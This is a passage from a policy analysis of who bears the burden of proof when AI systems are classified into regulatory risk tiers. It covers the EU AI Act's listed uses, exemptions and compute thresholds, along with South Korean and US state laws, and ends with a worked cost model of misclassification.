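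Liability works best when a victim knows about the harm, can trace its cause and has lost enough to make a lawsuit worthwhile. A rejected applicant may meet none of these conditions. Class actions help with small losses, but someone still has to discover the pattern. Even when an injury is serious, its cause can be hard to trace. The Dow workers had probably been exposed to several carcinogens, so any of their families who sued over benzene would have faced the same doubt the researchers had about which one was the cause.

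The law can make it easier for victims to sue over harm caused by AI systems. The European Commission proposed a directive in 2022 that would have given victims access to evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, a presumption that the provider's fault caused the harm. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. In the US, the White House wants to stop states from penalising developers when a third party uses their models unlawfully, and it warns against "open-ended liability" in its recommendations on child safety. It would let states keep enforcing general laws on fraud and consumer protection, but a victim of a crime committed with a model might be able to sue only the criminal.

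Liability is less effective at deterring very large harms, because a company cannot pay out more than it has. Suppose a developer with $2 billion in assets runs a 1 in 1,000 risk of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $100 million, but the developer can expect to pay only $2 million of it, so liability gives it far too little reason to be careful. Compulsory insurance would help, but an insurer would want evidence of safety before it sold a policy. The developer would again have to make its case in advance, to a private company instead of a regulator.

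Thierer accepts controls in advance for the worst risks, and so do Kretschmer and colleagues, who would make an exception for AI with a risk profile like that of nuclear technology. Thierer would reserve the strictest controls for harms that are, for example, highly probable, irreversible or catastrophic, and he puts autonomous weapons in that group. He expects critics to prove that a technology is dangerous enough for such controls, which is difficult when the evidence is inside a company. VandeHei and Allen report that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' strongest internal models are now too dangerous to release. An outside critic could not test those models to check whether the employees are right.

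## The case for splitting the burden, and how the EU does it for listed uses

A third rule splits the burden. A fact that anyone can easily check sets the default tier, and the party that knows more about the system may then rebut that default. Under the black lung rules, the length of a miner's employment, which is fairly easy to check, determines who has to bring evidence about the cause of the disease. For an AI system, this fact could be the use the developer markets it for.

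Supporters of splitting the burden accept a premise from each side. They agree that most AI is harmless, so demanding proof from every developer is wasteful, and that developers know more about their systems than regulators do, so a regulator who had to prove everything would often fail. With a list of sensitive uses, developers have to provide proof only for the products most likely to need it.

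Suppose a market has 10,000 AI products, of which 200 are dangerous enough to warrant high-tier duties. If every developer has to prove low risk, the makers of 9,800 harmless products must do so. Putting the burden on the regulator instead means it must find the 200 dangerous products among all 10,000. Now suppose developers have to prove low risk only for uses on a list written by legislators, and the list covers 400 products, including 160 of the dangerous ones. Then only 240 harmless products need such proof, and the regulator has 40 dangerous products left to find. These numbers are invented, and the advantage depends on how well the list tracks danger. A list that covered 400 products at random would include only about eight of the 200.

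The fact that sets the default should also be hard to fake. A miner would struggle to fake ten years of employment, but a software firm writes its own sales material and can word it to avoid the listed uses.

### The two recruitment tools under Article 6

The EU splits the burden this way for the uses in Annex III of the AI Act. The annex names eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement, and lists specific uses within each. In recruitment, it covers systems that providers intend for choosing people, in particular for placing targeted job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. Whether a system is on the list depends on the provider's stated purpose, so nobody has to measure its effect on applicants first.

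The ranker is clearly on the list. According to the European Commission's draft guidelines, whether a recruiter can overrule it makes no difference at this stage, because human involvement does not change the tool's purpose. The high tier requires human oversight, so a provider cannot leave the tier just by promising oversight.

The formatter's maker can make more arguments. If the tool only follows fixed rules written by a programmer, it may not be an AI system. The European Commission notes that the Act covers only software that meets its definition, which requires a system to infer from its input how to produce its output. If the formatter meets the definition, its maker can still argue that it is not a listed use. The draft suggests that software that displays an unaltered employment history, without assessing anyone's suitability, may fall outside the recruitment entry. But the draft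 also describes converting file formats as a preparatory task, which would make the formatter a listed use but exempt it.

The formatter avoids the high tier whether it is off the list or listed but exempt, but the maker's burden of production differs. The maker has to document and register its view of the tier only if the tool is listed but exempt.

Article 6 exempts a listed system that meets any one of four conditions. They appear in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the amended Act:

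- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicates or sorting documents into fixed folders.
- It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete, for example by flagging contradictions in a finished report.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. A tool that looks for anomalies in a teacher's grading could qualify.
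- It performs a preparatory task, such as indexing or searching files, before someone makes the assessment.

A small change in design can decide whether a product is exempt. One of the European Commission's examples is a tool that writes job descriptions. If a recruiter supplies the tasks and required qualifications and the tool only writes them up, the tool performs a narrow procedural task and is exempt. If the tool works out the qualifications itself from a general description of the job, it is high-risk, because it then influences who can get the job.

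The formatter's maker would rely on the first or last condition. But the formatter silently drops sections it cannot parse, which could weaken the claim to an exemption. In an example about visa files, the Commission would exempt a tool that scans and sorts documents only if it does not filter out or hide any of them. The maker could reply that the omissions are accidental and that the exemption depends on what the tool is for. An authority might answer that a maker who knows about the omissions and doesn't fix them has accepted them as part of the design.

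None of the four conditions requires the provider to measure harm, so eligibility for the exemption is easier to prove and check than low risk itself. The drawback is that some systems will stay in the high tier despite good evidence that they are safe. Even an excellent field study showing that applicants fare better with a ranking tool than without it would not qualify the tool for the exemption, because ranking applicants is neither procedural nor preparatory.

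The tool's effect can still matter in a close case. The exemption is meant for systems that do not materially influence decisions, and the Commission wants authorities to read its conditions with that purpose in mind. If recruiters read only the first page of results from the formatter's database, the formatter's maker may have to explain why the order of the results isn't a ranking.

### The bar on profiling

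The bar on profiling applies even to a system that meets one of the four conditions. Any AI tool that handles CVs processes personal data automatically, so the remaining element in the European Commission's draft, the aim of evaluating a person, distinguishes the ranker from the formatter. Sorting people by age or height need not be profiling, because evaluation requires some prediction, assessment or judgement. A formatter that copies out the dates of each job is therefore not profiling, but one that labels a CV with no gaps "reliable" probably is.

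The person profiled doesn't have to be an applicant. The Commission describes a tool that compares a company's hiring decisions with its earlier ones to find inconsistencies. The tool could meet the third condition, but it is high-risk because it also profiles the recruiters who held the interviews by evaluating their personal characteristics.

For recruitment software, the bar on exempting profiling tools removes most of the exemption's value. Employers mainly buy such software to learn about candidates, and a tool that evaluates candidates is likely to be profiling them. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, a briefing from an Irish law firm, concludes that the exemption "offers limited relief". Providers can in principle rebut the presumption that listed uses are high-risk, but in recruitment they can do so mainly for clerical tools.

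A provider cannot avoid the high tier by dividing a product into harmless-looking parts. If one firm sells the two tools as a package, with the formatter preparing CVs for the ranker to score, the Commission would treat the package as a single high-risk system. The formatter would keep its exemption only if it were separable and its output did not materially influence decisions. This may be hard on a firm that makes only the formatter if a customer connects it to another firm's ranker, though the firm could point out that it never intended the combination.

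### The provider's assessment and the authority's response

The European Commission expects the provider's written assessment to describe what the system is for, why it is on the list, which of the four conditions it meets and why, and why it does not profile anyone. The assessment doesn't require test results, so the formatter's maker could write it in an afternoon.

The maker of a tool that ranks job applicants could falsely claim that it is only a filing aid. But the maker would have to explain in writing why comparing applicants with a job description doesn't evaluate them, and an authority could later use that explanation as evidence of bad faith. Having to write an assessment may deter some false claims even if nobody reads most of the documents.

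After these steps, the provider may sell the system without meeting any of the high-tier duties. Article 80 then requires the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, to evaluate the classification if it has "sufficient reason to consider" that an exempted system is high-risk. If it finds the system is high-risk, it must order the provider to comply and may set a deadline. A provider that misses the deadline faces a fine, and the authority can eventually restrict the product or take it off the market.

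The Act is lenient towards honest mistakes. In the amended text from Osborne Clarke, the authority can fine a provider for the misclassification itself only if it establishes that the provider did so to circumvent the high-tier requirements. A provider that made an honest mistake has to start meeting requirements that already applied to it, but keeps what it earned in the meantime. This is fair to a small firm that misread a difficult rule. It also means that a provider with a doubtful but arguable case loses little by trying the exemption first.

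Article 80 also makes it less clear who bears the burden of persuasion. The wording of the draft guidelines suggests that the provider loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. But the authority needs a reason to open an evaluation, and it must "find" that the system is high-risk before it can order anything. A provider could argue in court that an authority with evenly balanced evidence has not made that finding. The Act does not specify which reading is right. The authority clearly bears the burden of proving bad faith.

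Article 80 also has a gap. By its wording, it covers systems that the provider has exempted under Article 6, but not systems that the provider considers to be off the list. If the formatter's maker considers it off the list, the authority would probably have to rely on other powers. Article 79, for example, applies when the authority has sufficient reason to consider that a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A provider that makes this stronger claim therefore has less paperwork than one that claims an exemption, and the authority may need more evidence to challenge it.

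The authority's position is stronger when it can demand evidence. The European Union's July 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, gives the Commission's AI Office exclusive supervision of most AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The AI Office may order these companies to give it access to their systems and explain them, and it may inspect their premises. A company that refuses to answer can face a daily penalty of up to 5% of its average daily income or worldwide turnover. The AI Office would normally handle a CV ranker that a frontier developer built on its own model, while a national authority would handle one that a small firm built on somebody else's model.

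### Systems already on the market

None of this will apply to many existing products, at least for a while. A high-risk system in an Annex III area that goes on the market before 2 December 2027 comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. Under the EU's amendment, a provider that has lawfully sold even one unit before that date may keep selling units of the same type and model without extra obligations or certification.

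The ranker's maker could therefore sell an unchanged version to private employers in 2029 without proving anything about its tier, while a competitor with a newer and perhaps safer product would have to comply. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if unchanged. Software changes often, so the exception may not protect many products for long, though that depends on which updates count as a significant change. A maker who wants to keep the exception also has a reason not to improve the product.

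Legislators gave practical reasons for the late start. The European Parliament's research service reports that European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards that providers would use to show compliance. Until the start date, the default tier for recruitment software exists in law but imposes no duties on anyone.

### Where the Commission has to make the case

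The burden is reversed for uses outside the list. For example, Annex III doesn't mention software that ranks would-be tenants for private landlords by how quiet they are likely to be, without scoring their credit. Such software may well harm people in the same way as a CV ranker, but its maker has nothing to prove, and an authority cannot put it in the high-risk tier just by showing that it is dangerous.

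The Commission could add this use to the list under Article 7 if it showed that the use belongs to one of the eight existing areas and poses a risk at least as great as that of systems already listed. To meet the first condition, it might argue that rented housing is an essential private service. Legislators would have to amend the Act to add a use outside the eight areas.

Article 7 gives the Commission eleven criteria for judging the risk, including how many people a system could affect, whether they can opt out, how easily the result can be reversed, and how much good the system does. The Commission must consider both harm that has already occurred and "significant concerns" about likely harm, and it may rely on documented allegations submitted to national authorities, so it doesn't have to wait for proven injuries. This is a lighter burden than the one the plurality put on OSHA in the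 Benzene case, which required a finding that a significant risk was more likely than not. The comparison with existing entries also helps the Commission, because it need only show that ranking tenants is as risky as ranking applicants, not how risky either is.

The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can still block an addition. According to the European Union's amendment, each has three months to object, and either can extend that by another three. The Commission must also justify removing a use from the list, by showing that the system no longer poses any significant risk and that the removal would not reduce the overall level of protection.

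The Commission also bears the burden when it wants to change the four exemption conditions. It may add or modify a condition if it has "concrete and reliable evidence" that some listed systems pose no significant risk. It must delete a condition if it has the same kind of evidence that deletion is necessary to maintain the level of protection. The Act doesn't define "concrete and reliable", but the standard is presumably higher than for adding a use to the list, which allegations can support.

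A field study that could not exempt a single ranker might help persuade the Commission to write a new condition, but this would not help much. According to the text from Osborne Clarke, the Commission's power covers only the four conditions. The bar on profiling is in a separate paragraph, which only legislators can change, so a harmless ranker that profiles applicants would remain in the high tier even under a new condition written for it.

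### Other facts that set the tier

AI in a regulated product is high-risk by default if it is a safety component of the product, or the product itself, and the product needs an independent safety check before sale. The four exemptions don't apply, so disputes are mostly about what counts as a safety component.

The July 2026 amendment narrowed the term "safety component" because legislators thought the old definition risked putting too many systems in the high tier. The definition now excludes software that serves only convenience, efficiency or performance, unless its failure would endanger someone's health or safety. For example, an AI system that shortens waiting times for a lift would normally stay out of the high tier. But if a fault in it could open the doors between floors, it would be a safety component whatever its maker called it. The provider's description of the purpose matters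 less here than for recruitment software, because an engineer can test what happens when the system fails.

The amendment also stops an independent check from putting a product's AI in the high-risk tier when the check is required only because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. For the most capable general-purpose models, the Act relies on another measurable fact, the amount of computation used in training.

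### The draft guidelines

The provider's burden depends largely on how authorities interpret the exemption. The European Commission argues in its draft guidelines that authorities should read the four conditions narrowly, because the exemption departs from rules that protect fundamental rights. This resembles a burden of persuasion, but it resolves doubts about what the law means rather than about the facts. If the evidence about the formatter and the meaning of "narrow procedural task" are both unclear, the formatter's maker is at a disadvantage on both.

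The draft is stricter still with general-purpose systems. A recruiter can paste fifty CVs into a general chatbot and ask for the best five, even though nobody designed it for recruitment. The European Commission would look at how the provider presents the chatbot. If the instructions, terms of service and advertising describe a tool for almost anything and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the chatbot's intended purpose includes those uses and it is high-risk. This applies especially when its capabilities make such uses feasible and foreseeable. A clause forbidding recruitment would not be enough if an advertisement showed the chatbot choosing whom to interview.

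Silence therefore counts against the provider. This makes the easily proved fact harder to manipulate, because the provider cannot leave a profitable use unmentioned and rely on customers to discover it. But the provider can still escape the presumption by drafting its documents carefully, without changing the chatbot. If an employer then adapts the chatbot to rank applicants anyway, the employer may legally become the provider and take on the high-tier duties. Those duties could be a heavy burden for a company that knows far less about the model than its developer does.

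The Act may not support this reading. It defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, and the draft acknowledges that foreseeable misuse falls outside that definition. Yet the draft counts foreseeable uses as intended unless the provider has clearly excluded them. The Commission can reply that someone who sells a tool for every purpose intends each of them. The Court of Justice may eventually have to decide.

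The guidelines are not binding, but Article 80 instructs authorities to evaluate classifications on the basis of the exemption conditions "and the Commission guidelines". Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, says national authorities are expected to follow the guidelines. Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, advises that a provider that departs from them needs a file setting out its reasons. In practice, a provider that disagrees with the Commission will have to produce more evidence than one that agrees.

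The Act required the Commission to publish the guidelines by 2 February 2026. A draft came out in May, more than three months late, and the Commission extended the consultation on it by a month, to 23 July. Secure Privacy and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded report that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. As of early December, the May draft still appears to be the latest version, so the narrow reading and the rule on general-purpose systems could change.

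### The dispute over registration

The original Act required a provider that used the exemption to write the assessment and to register itself and the system in an EU database. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to abolish the registration requirement. It argued that registration was a disproportionate burden for systems that were not high-risk, and that authorities could still ask for the provider's assessment.

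Civil society groups objected that providers could then exempt themselves without the public knowing. The Commission's argument assumes that the exempted systems are not high-risk, which is what the register is meant to help people check. At this stage, only the provider has made that judgment, and an authority can hardly request an assessment from a company it doesn't know about.

The European Union's amendment keeps the duty to register but shortens the entry. It calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but says the requirements should be simpler and more proportionate. It removes the short summary of the provider's reasons and the list of member states where the system is available. The provider still has to give its name and contact details, the system's name, purpose and status, and the exemption condition it relies on.

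A journalist who looks up the formatter, or an employer thinking of buying it, will therefore see that its maker claims it performs, say, a narrow procedural task, but not the maker's reasons. Authorities lose less, because they can request the full assessment from any provider in the database. But the Irish authority, for instance, can no longer learn from the entry whether anyone sells the formatter in Ireland.

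The change probably saves providers very little work. They must already explain their reasons in the assessment, so the summary would have meant copying a few sentences. The public loses a way to compare how companies justify the same exemption, and the Commission may lose some of the evidence it would need to show that providers are abusing one of the conditions.

Entries for some of the most sensitive systems, those used in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control, go into a restricted section of the database that the public cannot see. In the text from Osborne Clarke, these entries also omit the condition the provider relied on to claim an exemption. An authority with access would have to ask the provider for it, and an outsider could not find out that the system had been exempted.

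### South Korea's confirmation procedure

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires a company to first review whether its system is "high-impact", the Act's equivalent of the high tier. This category covers systems in listed areas, such as hiring, that may significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. A company that is still unsure can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm the classification, and the ministry can consult experts before it replies.

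The company still has to describe its system, so it keeps much of the burden of production, but the ministry has to reach a conclusion. The formatter's maker would benefit most. Under the EU's rules, it can ask the European Commission's AI Act service desk or the market surveillance authority questions, but the draft guidelines don't describe the replies as decisions on the tier. It may not learn whether it read the rules correctly until an authority opens an evaluation, and by then it may have hundreds of customers.

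Official confirmation costs the government more. The ministry needs staff who can judge products as different as recruitment and medical tools, and if it is slow, cautious companies will delay sales while bolder ones go ahead. A confirmation may also go out of date when the developer updates the product, so someone has to decide which changes require a new request.

Because the request is optional, the procedure does little to uncover companies that misclassify their systems on purpose. The formatter's maker might ask because it doesn't know how its tool should be classified, but the ranker's maker has good reason not to ask if it hopes to sell its tool as a filing aid.

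## Compute and revenue thresholds for the most capable models

A list of sensitive uses is a poor guide to the risk of a general-purpose model, because one model can write poems, rank job applicants and look for flaws in a bank's software. EU legislators therefore sort these models by the amount of computation used to train them, and some American states also look at the developer's revenue. Both are easier to establish than risk. But a threshold can capture a fairly harmless model or miss a dangerous one, so legislators also have to decide whether a model's classification can be challenged and, if so, who must prove it wrong.

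### Training compute as a stand-in for capability

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. Engineers usually count floating-point operations, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. A common approximation for language models is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *C* is the training compute, *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. With 20 trillion tokens it would need 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

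Models with more parameters and more data have generally been more capable, and compute combines the two in a single number. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call compute "an imperfect proxy" but consider it reasonably easy for providers to estimate. Providers also know it before there is a finished model to test, because they have to reserve computing capacity before training starts. And it is harder to manipulate than a stated purpose, because anyone training a very large model has to pay for the computation.

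The Commission also uses a lower figure, 10²³ training operations, as a rough indication of whether a model is general-purpose, which evidence can correct in either direction. A model above that figure that generates language, images or video is probably general-purpose. But a speech transcriber trained with 10²⁴ operations is not, if transcribing is all it does well, and an unusually versatile model below the figure still counts. Crossing 10²⁵ has greater consequences because it moves the burden of proof from the Commission to the provider.

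### Above the threshold

Article 51 of the AI Act creates a tier for general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly those whose highly advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm. Providers in this tier must test their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. A model enters the tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", defined as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also put a model in the tier by its own decision.

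The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate their compute before the main training run begins, so a company that plans to use 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations should give notice before it has a model. The notice must state the estimate to two significant figures and explain the method. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider must keep monitoring its compute, including any further training after release. A provider that fails to give required notice may be fined, and the Commission can still designate the model.

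With its notification, the provider may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model is an exception and presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The Commission then accepts or rejects the arguments. Before rejecting them, it must send the provider a draft decision and hear its objections.

The provider's duties apply from the time the model meets the threshold and continue while the Commission considers the provider's arguments. They end only if the Commission accepts the arguments and informs the provider. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, so the provider must keep meeting them however long it takes. By contrast, the maker of a CV formatter can take its tool out of the high-risk tier by writing up its own assessment, and can then start selling it.

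### What counts as evidence

A provider's most promising argument is that its model is not among the most advanced. The European Commission asks for actual or forecast benchmark results, and strongly advises providers to add any other evidence of capability, such as the model's architecture, its training data and the tools it will be able to use. It also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold. The provider of a model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations that scores well below the leading models would have a reasonable case.

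The Commission does not accept excellent safeguards as a reason for a model with leading scores to leave the tier, because in its view the risk still exists and the provider must keep assessing and reducing it. The provider can use the same safeguards to show that it complies with the tier's duties. In principle, a provider could argue that a model with high-impact capabilities presents no systemic risk for some other reason, but it is hard to think of one. A model whose abilities were confined to a harmless field might not be general-purpose.

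A provider that notifies the Commission before training a model has to rely on forecasts. It might train several small versions, plot their scores against compute and extrapolate to the full model. Such forecasts can miss abilities that appear only in the finished model. After the Commission accepts an exception, the provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially or the evidence turns out to have been misleading, and the Commission can then reverse its decision.

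The standard of proof is somewhat unclear. The Commission says the provider bears "the burden of adducing evidence" against the presumption, and that it will check whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Taken alone, that could mean a provider only has to raise a serious and obvious doubt. But under Article 52, the Commission must reject arguments that are not sufficiently substantiated if the provider "was not able to demonstrate" the absence of systemic risk. This sounds like a burden of persuasion, although the EU's Court of Justice could read the Article differently.

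The comparison with the most advanced models also changes over time. The Commission expects the capability level that counts as "high-impact" to rise as models improve, so a model that belonged in the tier in 2024 might not qualify two years later. Yet Article 52 provides for arguments against classification only with the notification. Providers have an express right to request reassessment if the Commission designated their model on its own criteria, but not if the model entered the tier by exceeding the threshold. The Commission might still agree to reassess a model that entered that way.

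### Below the threshold

Below 10²⁵ operations, the burden of proof is on the Commission. It may designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, if it concludes that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a model with high-impact capabilities.

The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include the number of users, how easily use of the model can grow, and its access to tools, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). The annex also presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. This presumption makes part of the Commission's case easier to prove, because counting users is easier than measuring danger. Neither Article 52 nor the guidelines specify how strong the rest of the evidence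 must be.

If two models have the same abilities, but one was trained with 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations and the other, by a more efficient method, with 9 × 10²⁴, only the first model's provider has to notify the Commission. That provider also has to comply with the extra duties from the day the model meets the threshold. The second provider's extra duties would begin only when the Commission informed it of a designation, and the Commission would first have to notice the model and collect evidence about it.

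Once the Commission has designated a model, the provider bears the burden of getting the designation removed. It must wait six months and then offer "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. It can't use this procedure to argue that the Commission misread the original evidence, and would have to take that complaint to court. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider has to wait another six months before asking again.

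### The record so far

The European Commission has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) described the tier but named no model in it. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. As of early December, it does not appear to have published one, or to have announced any designation or successful rebuttal. A rebuttal could have succeeded without publicity, because the list need only name the models in the tier.

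Models above the threshold enter the tier automatically, so it can contain models even without any designations. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their extra duties.

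Nobody seems to have an official count of the models above 10²⁵. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) attributes a count of more than 30 in May to the research group Epoch AI. In April, Tech Jacks Solutions had reported Epoch's count as 12. It seems more likely that the two counts covered different things than that more than 18 new models appeared in a few weeks, so neither figure is reliable.

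The Commission also depends on providers for the compute estimates. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a November open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complained that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results.

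The Commission has gained some powers that could help. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) reproduces a regulation, in force since 10 August, on how the Commission evaluates models. The Commission can demand access to source code and to a model's weights (the trained values of its parameters), including every level of access the provider's own staff have. It can also require the provider to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators did. But the regulation covers evaluations and proceedings that may lead to fines, and adds no timetable for deciding whether a model is an exception under Article 52.

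### The dispute over updating the threshold

The compute threshold is still 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The EU's July 2026 amendment, as reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), did not change Articles 51 and 52, and the Commission doesn't appear to have used its separate power to change the figure. That power is arguably also a duty, because under Article 51, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, the Commission "shall" amend the thresholds when necessary for them to reflect the state of the art.

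France and Germany want a higher threshold, to reduce the burden on their own companies. According to Bertuzzi's (2025) report for the regulatory news service MLex, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, along with a rebuttal mechanism. Article 52 already contains one, so presumably they wanted a clearer or easier procedure.

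There is also an argument for lowering the threshold. The law firm Pinsent Masons noted in 2025 that a lower figure would reflect the impact of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models had performed well with comparatively little computation. The firm thought a higher figure would fit the EU's efforts to reduce regulation.

One side worries that the threshold of 10²⁵ operations will become too high, and the other that it will become too low. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. A capability that took 10²⁵ operations would take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ two years later. If that capability is dangerous in itself, such as giving competent help with a biological weapon, the threshold becomes too high. But the Act's definition compares a model with the most advanced ones. As leading developers use more compute, a model just above 10²⁵ falls further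 behind theirs, so under that definition the threshold becomes too low.

Raising the threshold also shifts the burden of proof from providers to the Commission. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 models exceed 10²⁵ operations and 10 of them exceed 10²⁶. With the threshold at 10²⁵, the providers of the 20 models below 10²⁶ must argue for exceptions one by one. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10²⁶, those 20 would be outside the tier unless it made a case for designating each one. A higher threshold is therefore safer if the Commission is ready to designate models.

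The European Commission may not update its compute threshold. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in February that an internal document gave low priority to the rules on criteria for designating models. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. But in April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, even though tens of models were likely to exceed the threshold in the coming months.

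### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier developers", who have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. This threshold is ten times the EU's. All frontier developers must publish some information about new models and report critical safety incidents. Those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year are "large frontier developers" and must also publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks.

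SB 53 has no equivalent of the EU's rebuttal. A developer can dispute the number of operations or the size of its revenue, but if both figures are right, it can't avoid the classification by showing that its model is harmless. This resembles the irrebuttable presumption about X-rays in the black lung rules. If the state's attorney general sued for a penalty, the state would normally have to prove that the developer exceeded the thresholds, but not that the model was dangerous.

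California's officials also cannot bring a dangerous model under the law if it was trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions each year, starting by January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. Until it does, an unusually efficient model that falls below the threshold would stay outside the law, regardless of any evidence that it is dangerous.

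New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same revenue figure for large developers. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027 and also covers large frontier developers. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of them, starting in 2028. Neither law seems to offer a procedure like the one in Article 52. Illinois's audits apply to developers the law already covers, so a good result presumably wouldn't release a developer from the tier.

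The revenue threshold partly addresses the complaint that regulation favours incumbents, because it spares small companies the heaviest duties. Revenue is a reasonable measure of who can pay for compliance but a poor measure of risk. A start-up with $5 billion from investors and no sales could train a model as powerful as any on the market without counting as a "large" developer. But a retailer's AI subsidiary that trained a big enough model could count as one because of its parent company's grocery revenue.

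### Certainty and error

A fixed threshold avoids much of the argument over which models are covered. A developer can work out whether it will be covered before it commits the money to a model, and a regulator can tell that a model is covered without understanding it. California benefits most, since nobody there has to prove anything about risk to determine the tier. Its law also requires relatively little of the developers it covers. The developer of a weak model that exceeds 10²⁶ operations mainly has to publish documents and report incidents.

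A compute threshold depends on the relation between training compute and capability, which developers keep changing. They can train a small model on the output of a large one, so it learns some of the same skills with far less computation. They can also let a finished model work for longer on each question, which may improve its answers without adding to its training compute. A model that relies on either technique may be much more capable than its training compute suggests.

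The EU can correct such errors case by case, but its procedure works better for models above the threshold. Providers hold the test results, and those with a weak model above 10²⁵ operations have a strong reason to submit them. A provider with a powerful model below the threshold has no reason to volunteer its results, and the Commission may not know that the model deserves attention. As methods become more efficient, the Commission will probably have to find more of the models that belong in the tier without providers' help.

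## Which classification mistake costs more

Any rule for sorting AI systems will put some of them in the wrong tier. A legislature deciding where to place the burden of proof therefore needs to know how serious each kind of mistake is and how often it would happen.

### The cutoff

As before, let *p* be the probability that a system is truly high-risk. Let *C* be the cost of putting a low-risk system in the high tier. Let *L* be the net loss from putting a high-risk system in the low tier, which is the harm the high-tier duties would have prevented minus the cost of meeting them. If those duties would prevent €1.05 million of harm and cost €50,000 to meet, *L* is €1 million.

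A system in the high tier is in the wrong tier with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost of putting it there is (1 − *p*) × *C*. The expected cost of putting it in the low tier is *p* × *L*. The high tier is cheaper when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which simplifies to

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

Suppose, using invented figures, that *C* is €50,000 and *L* is €1 million. The cutoff is then 50,000 / 1,050,000, or about 4.8%. A regulator who was 90% sure that a system was harmless should still put it in the high tier.

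The same cutoff can set the default for a whole group. Suppose nobody can yet tell 1,000 systems apart. If 100 of them are high-risk, a high-risk default over-classifies the other 900 and costs €45 million, while a low-risk default under-classifies the 100 and costs €100 million. If only 10 are high-risk, the high-risk default costs €49.5 million and the low-risk default costs €10 million. The two defaults cost about the same when 48 of the systems are high-risk.

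Thierer's point that most AI is harmless therefore doesn't settle which default is better. In the first case, 90% of the systems are harmless, yet the high default costs less than half as much as the low one. But the second case shows why a high default for all software would be wasteful. A list of sensitive uses is helpful if it separates groups of systems above the cutoff from groups below it.

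The cutoff also implies a standard of proof. On these figures, a developer who wants the low tier should have to show that low risk is at least 95.2% likely. By the same rule, a regulator who wants the high tier should have to show only a 4.8% chance of high risk. A more-likely-than-not standard would minimise losses from mistakes only if both kinds of mistake were equally bad.

### What a chance to rebut is worth

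A high default costs less if providers can rebut it. In the case with 100 high-risk systems, if every provider spends €10,000 on evidence, the evidence costs €10 million in total. If 80% of the low-risk systems and 10% of the high-risk ones then win an exemption, the 180 low-risk systems still in the high tier cost €9 million, and the 10 exempt high-risk systems cost €10 million. The total is €29 million, compared with €45 million for a high default that nobody can rebut.

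The saving depends on how well the procedure tells the two groups apart:

| Low-risk systems exempted | High-risk systems exempted | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 5% | €17.25 million |
| 80% | 10% | €29 million |
| 40% | 10% | €47 million |
| 80% | 30% | €49 million |
| 100% | 100% | €110 million |

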